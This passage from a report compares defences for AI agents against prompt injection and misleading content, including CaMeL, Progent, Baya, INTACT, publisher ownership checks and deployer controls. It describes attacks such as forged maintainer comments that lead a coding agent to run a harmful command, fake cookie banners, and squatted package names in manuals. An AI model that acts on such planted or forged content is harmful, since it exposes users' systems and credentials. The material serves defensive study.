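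In *INFUSE* (2026), a CaMeL-style control applied at the level of the command line did not clearly reduce attacks on any of five models. Neither did Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, with one possible exception among the ten comparisons. Progent also cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. Only a defence in the model itself produced a measurable improvement. The findings apply only to these adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, but they are a warning for deployers whose agents work mostly through a command line, where one tool can perform almost any action.

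In the forum case, a well-written policy would stop the agent from sending the account details. In the install case, the policy lets the bad line run if the company labels its manual as trusted. If the company labels it as untrusted, a strict policy blocks every install line, including the correct ones. In the relay case, the plan should include giving the customer a command from the manual.

A company could write a more precise rule. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with software that examines every path through a plan before any tool runs. In their notation, a rule for installations might be

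Always(install(*p*) ⇒ owner_verified(*p*)),

meaning that the agent may install a package *p* only after verifying its owner. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model how, so that it can add the missing step. The rule guarantees that a check takes place, but the company still has to supply a reliable way to identify owners.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a stranger's GitHub comment contains forged data that makes it appear to come from a project maintainer. A coding agent then runs a harmful command from the comment. The agent is still working on its user's task, but it is wrong about who wrote the comment. Against leading agent defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%.

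### Web agents with restricted actions

Websites are harder to protect because an agent often learns what it can do on a site only by reading its pages. To address this, Chow and colleagues listed each site's operations by hand, such as searching for products or editing a profile. Their agent, Baya, turns the user's request into a program that uses only those operations. It tests the program against simulated responses, and a separate process then runs it on the live site. If the program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times, but it receives only restricted error messages that contain no text from the site's users.

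The table compares Baya with agents that choose each step as they go. Chow and colleagues measured usefulness on 581 ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its steps | Average time per task | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with browser and site operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
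| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The attack figures overstate how dangerous the other agents were, because they count an attack as successful even if it only influenced an intermediate step. At most 5.6% of attacks reached their goal for any combination of model and site. Baya was also not always the most useful agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the genuine tasks in the forum attack tests, while the other two agents completed 91.7% and 100%.

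Iqbal's INTACT restricts what each part of a page can make the agent do. As a page loads, INTACT records which scripts created or changed each element, such as a link, button or paragraph. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of earlier actions that contains no text from the page. A paragraph can't direct the agent to click a button elsewhere, because INTACT never shows the model both together. The harness rejects actions that an element doesn't support and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

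Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real webpages, each with one attack added, and instructed the model to behave as if attackers had already fooled it. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got past INTACT's planner, and those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Almost all of these attacks were attempts to get the agent to use the attacker's own button or text field. Only 8 of the 545 attacks aimed at another part of the page got through.

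INTACT's drawback is mainly that it is slow. Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner, although Iqbal estimates that running some steps in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5. On 3.7% of tasks, a judge model found only the conventional plan suitable. This figure is an optimistic measure of lost usefulness, because nobody carried out the plans, and the judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans as unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Most users would see few interruptions, since 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks involved no third-party elements that needed consent.

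INTACT treats anything a site's own server delivers as trustworthy, so the manual's install line wouldn't trigger a consent request. A post on the company's own forum might not trigger one either, because the company's server delivers it, but the post still couldn't direct the agent to other parts of the page.

### Why a fixed plan can give a false answer

The limit that these designs share is easy to state. Let *f* be the program that an agent writes for a request, and let *d* be the documents it later reads. The agent's answer is then

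answer = *f*(*d*).

If the agent fixes the program *f* before reading the documents *d*, nothing in *d* can add an action to *f*. But the answer still depends on *d*, so if the manual contains the wrong package name, a correct program will return it.

Baya might repeat the mistake more reliably than an ordinary agent. Chow and colleagues found that in 616 of 627 runs, no model read any of the retrieved website content while the program was running. This prevents an attacker from using that content to persuade a model, but it also means there is no model that might question the install line. A program that extracts only the command could also leave out the warning beside it.

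Even when an agent follows a fixed plan, false content can influence which of the plan's permitted actions it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. One attack succeeded with a fake cookie banner, and another by altering pixels on the screen. Extra checks were added to defend against such attacks, but they struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without also obstructing ordinary tasks. An agent that planned in advance used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, and the extra checks raised this to 6.57 times.

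### What publishers can check

The company that wrote the manual can remove the danger at its source by checking who controls every package name, web address and phone number on a page before publishing it. The company should register any unclaimed names, correct the page where a stranger owns one, and warn anyone who may have used an old command.

The publisher has an advantage over any outside scanner because it knows which domain and package names it meant to own. It only has to compare the owner listed in the registry with its own accounts. It should repeat the check regularly, since a domain can lapse or a package can change hands while the page stays the same.

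For packages that already exist, the publisher can add a hash to the installation instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and an installer that checks it will reject a file that doesn't match. If a stranger later took over an abandoned package name and uploaded new software, the old instructions would not install it. The publisher has to update the hash with each release, and a hash can't help with a package that the company never created.

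These checks would protect customers in both the install case and the relay case, whichever agent or model read the page. They require some staff time, domain registration fees, and upkeep on each registry. Their effect on real incidents is untested. Correcting a page also doesn't correct its copies, as the invented package name in 237 GitHub repositories shows.

### What deployers can control

A deployer can restrict its agent to approved sources. If a support agent reads only the manual, strangers can no longer influence it through the forum, and it can't pick up a scammer's phone number from a review site. It also can't use answers that exist only on the forum. This loss could be considerable for a research agent, since user-written sites supplied 17–23% of the addresses retrieved in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Restricting sources also doesn't protect against mistakes in the manual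 itself.

Verified lists give stronger protection for the details most likely to cause harm. The deployer keeps a table of commands, phone numbers and login addresses, with the owner of each and the date someone last checked it. The model chooses an entry, such as "install command for the command-line tool", and the harness inserts the exact text into the reply. If the company has no telephone support, the table should record that so the agent doesn't search for a number.

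The harness could refuse to send any command that isn't on the list. This would block commands that the model invented or copied from a bad page, but it would also block correct answers to unusual questions. A mistake in the list would reach every customer, so the deployer has to check ownership as well as spelling. The method is untested on support agents, but it relies on simple lookups, so a company could easily try it.

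Visible citations are easy to add and let customers catch misquotations, though not mistakes in the manual itself. They are more useful to the company's staff, who can trace a complaint to the page that caused it.

Human review can prevent harm only if the reviewer can stop the action. Jarmak distinguishes reviews that only record an objection from those that block execution. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, approval settings greatly reduced successful attacks but also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can tire people until they confirm without thinking.

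Reviewing every reply would also be slow. In the earlier calculation, the support agent retrieves the faulty page in 600 conversations a month (20,000 × 0.03). At two minutes each, reviewing those replies would take 20 hours a month, and customers would have to wait. Nearly all the replies contain the same command, so it makes more sense to check the command once against the registry and approve it for reuse. A reviewer who compared it only with the manual would approve the stranger's package.

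When a mistake gets through, the deployer can correct past advice, but only if the harness recorded which passage the agent used for each reply. In the same calculation, 480 customers receive the bad command each month. The deployer can't tell which of them ran it, so it should warn them all and tell them how to remove the package and replace any exposed passwords or keys. It should also delete the command from the agent's memory and from any private copy of the manual. Recording the passages behind each reply uses storage and reduces customer privacy somewhat, and a warning can't undo a theft that has already happened.

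### The defences compared

For the defences that researchers haven't tested directly, the entries below are inferences from how they work.

| Defence | Forum case: compromised agent acts | Install case: misled agent acts | Relay case: misled agent advises | Direct tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Often works, never certain | Little help | Little help | Yes, with planted orders | Only the model's developer can do it |
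| Security prompts | Uncertain | Helps only with dangers the prompt names | Could help if the model can check outside facts | Yes, for package installation | Possible extra refusals |
| Pre-install hook | Helps only if the order is to install something | Works until the stranger's package is 30 days old | No effect | Yes, on the scenarios it was built for | False alarms, 0.5% for popular packages on name and source checks |
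| Ownership check | Helps only if the order is to install something | Should work | Should work if applied to replies | No | Keeping records of genuine owners |
| CaMeL and information-flow labels | Strong with suitable policies, weak in one command-line test | Lets the line run or blocks correct lines too | No effect | Yes | Fewer completed tasks in some tests |
| Baya | Strong | No effect | No effect | Yes | Longer waits and hand-built site interfaces |
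| INTACT | Strong against orders to act elsewhere on the page | No effect | No effect | Yes, on plans that nobody carried out | Slower planning and some consent requests |
| Publisher checks names and owners | No effect | Should work | Should work | No | Repeated checks and registrations |
| Approved sources | Works if the list excludes the forum | No effect | No effect | No | Lost coverage |
| Verified commands and contacts | Little help | Should work for listed commands | Should work for listed commands | No | Upkeep and refusals of unlisted requests |
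| Visible citations | No effect | No effect | Exposes misquotations but not a faulty manual | No | Customers have to check them |
| Human review with power to block | Can work | Can work if the reviewer checks ownership | Can work if the reviewer checks ownership | Partly, through approval settings | Delay and fatigue |
| Correcting past advice | Limits later harm | Limits later harm | Limits later harm | No | Record-keeping and loss of privacy |
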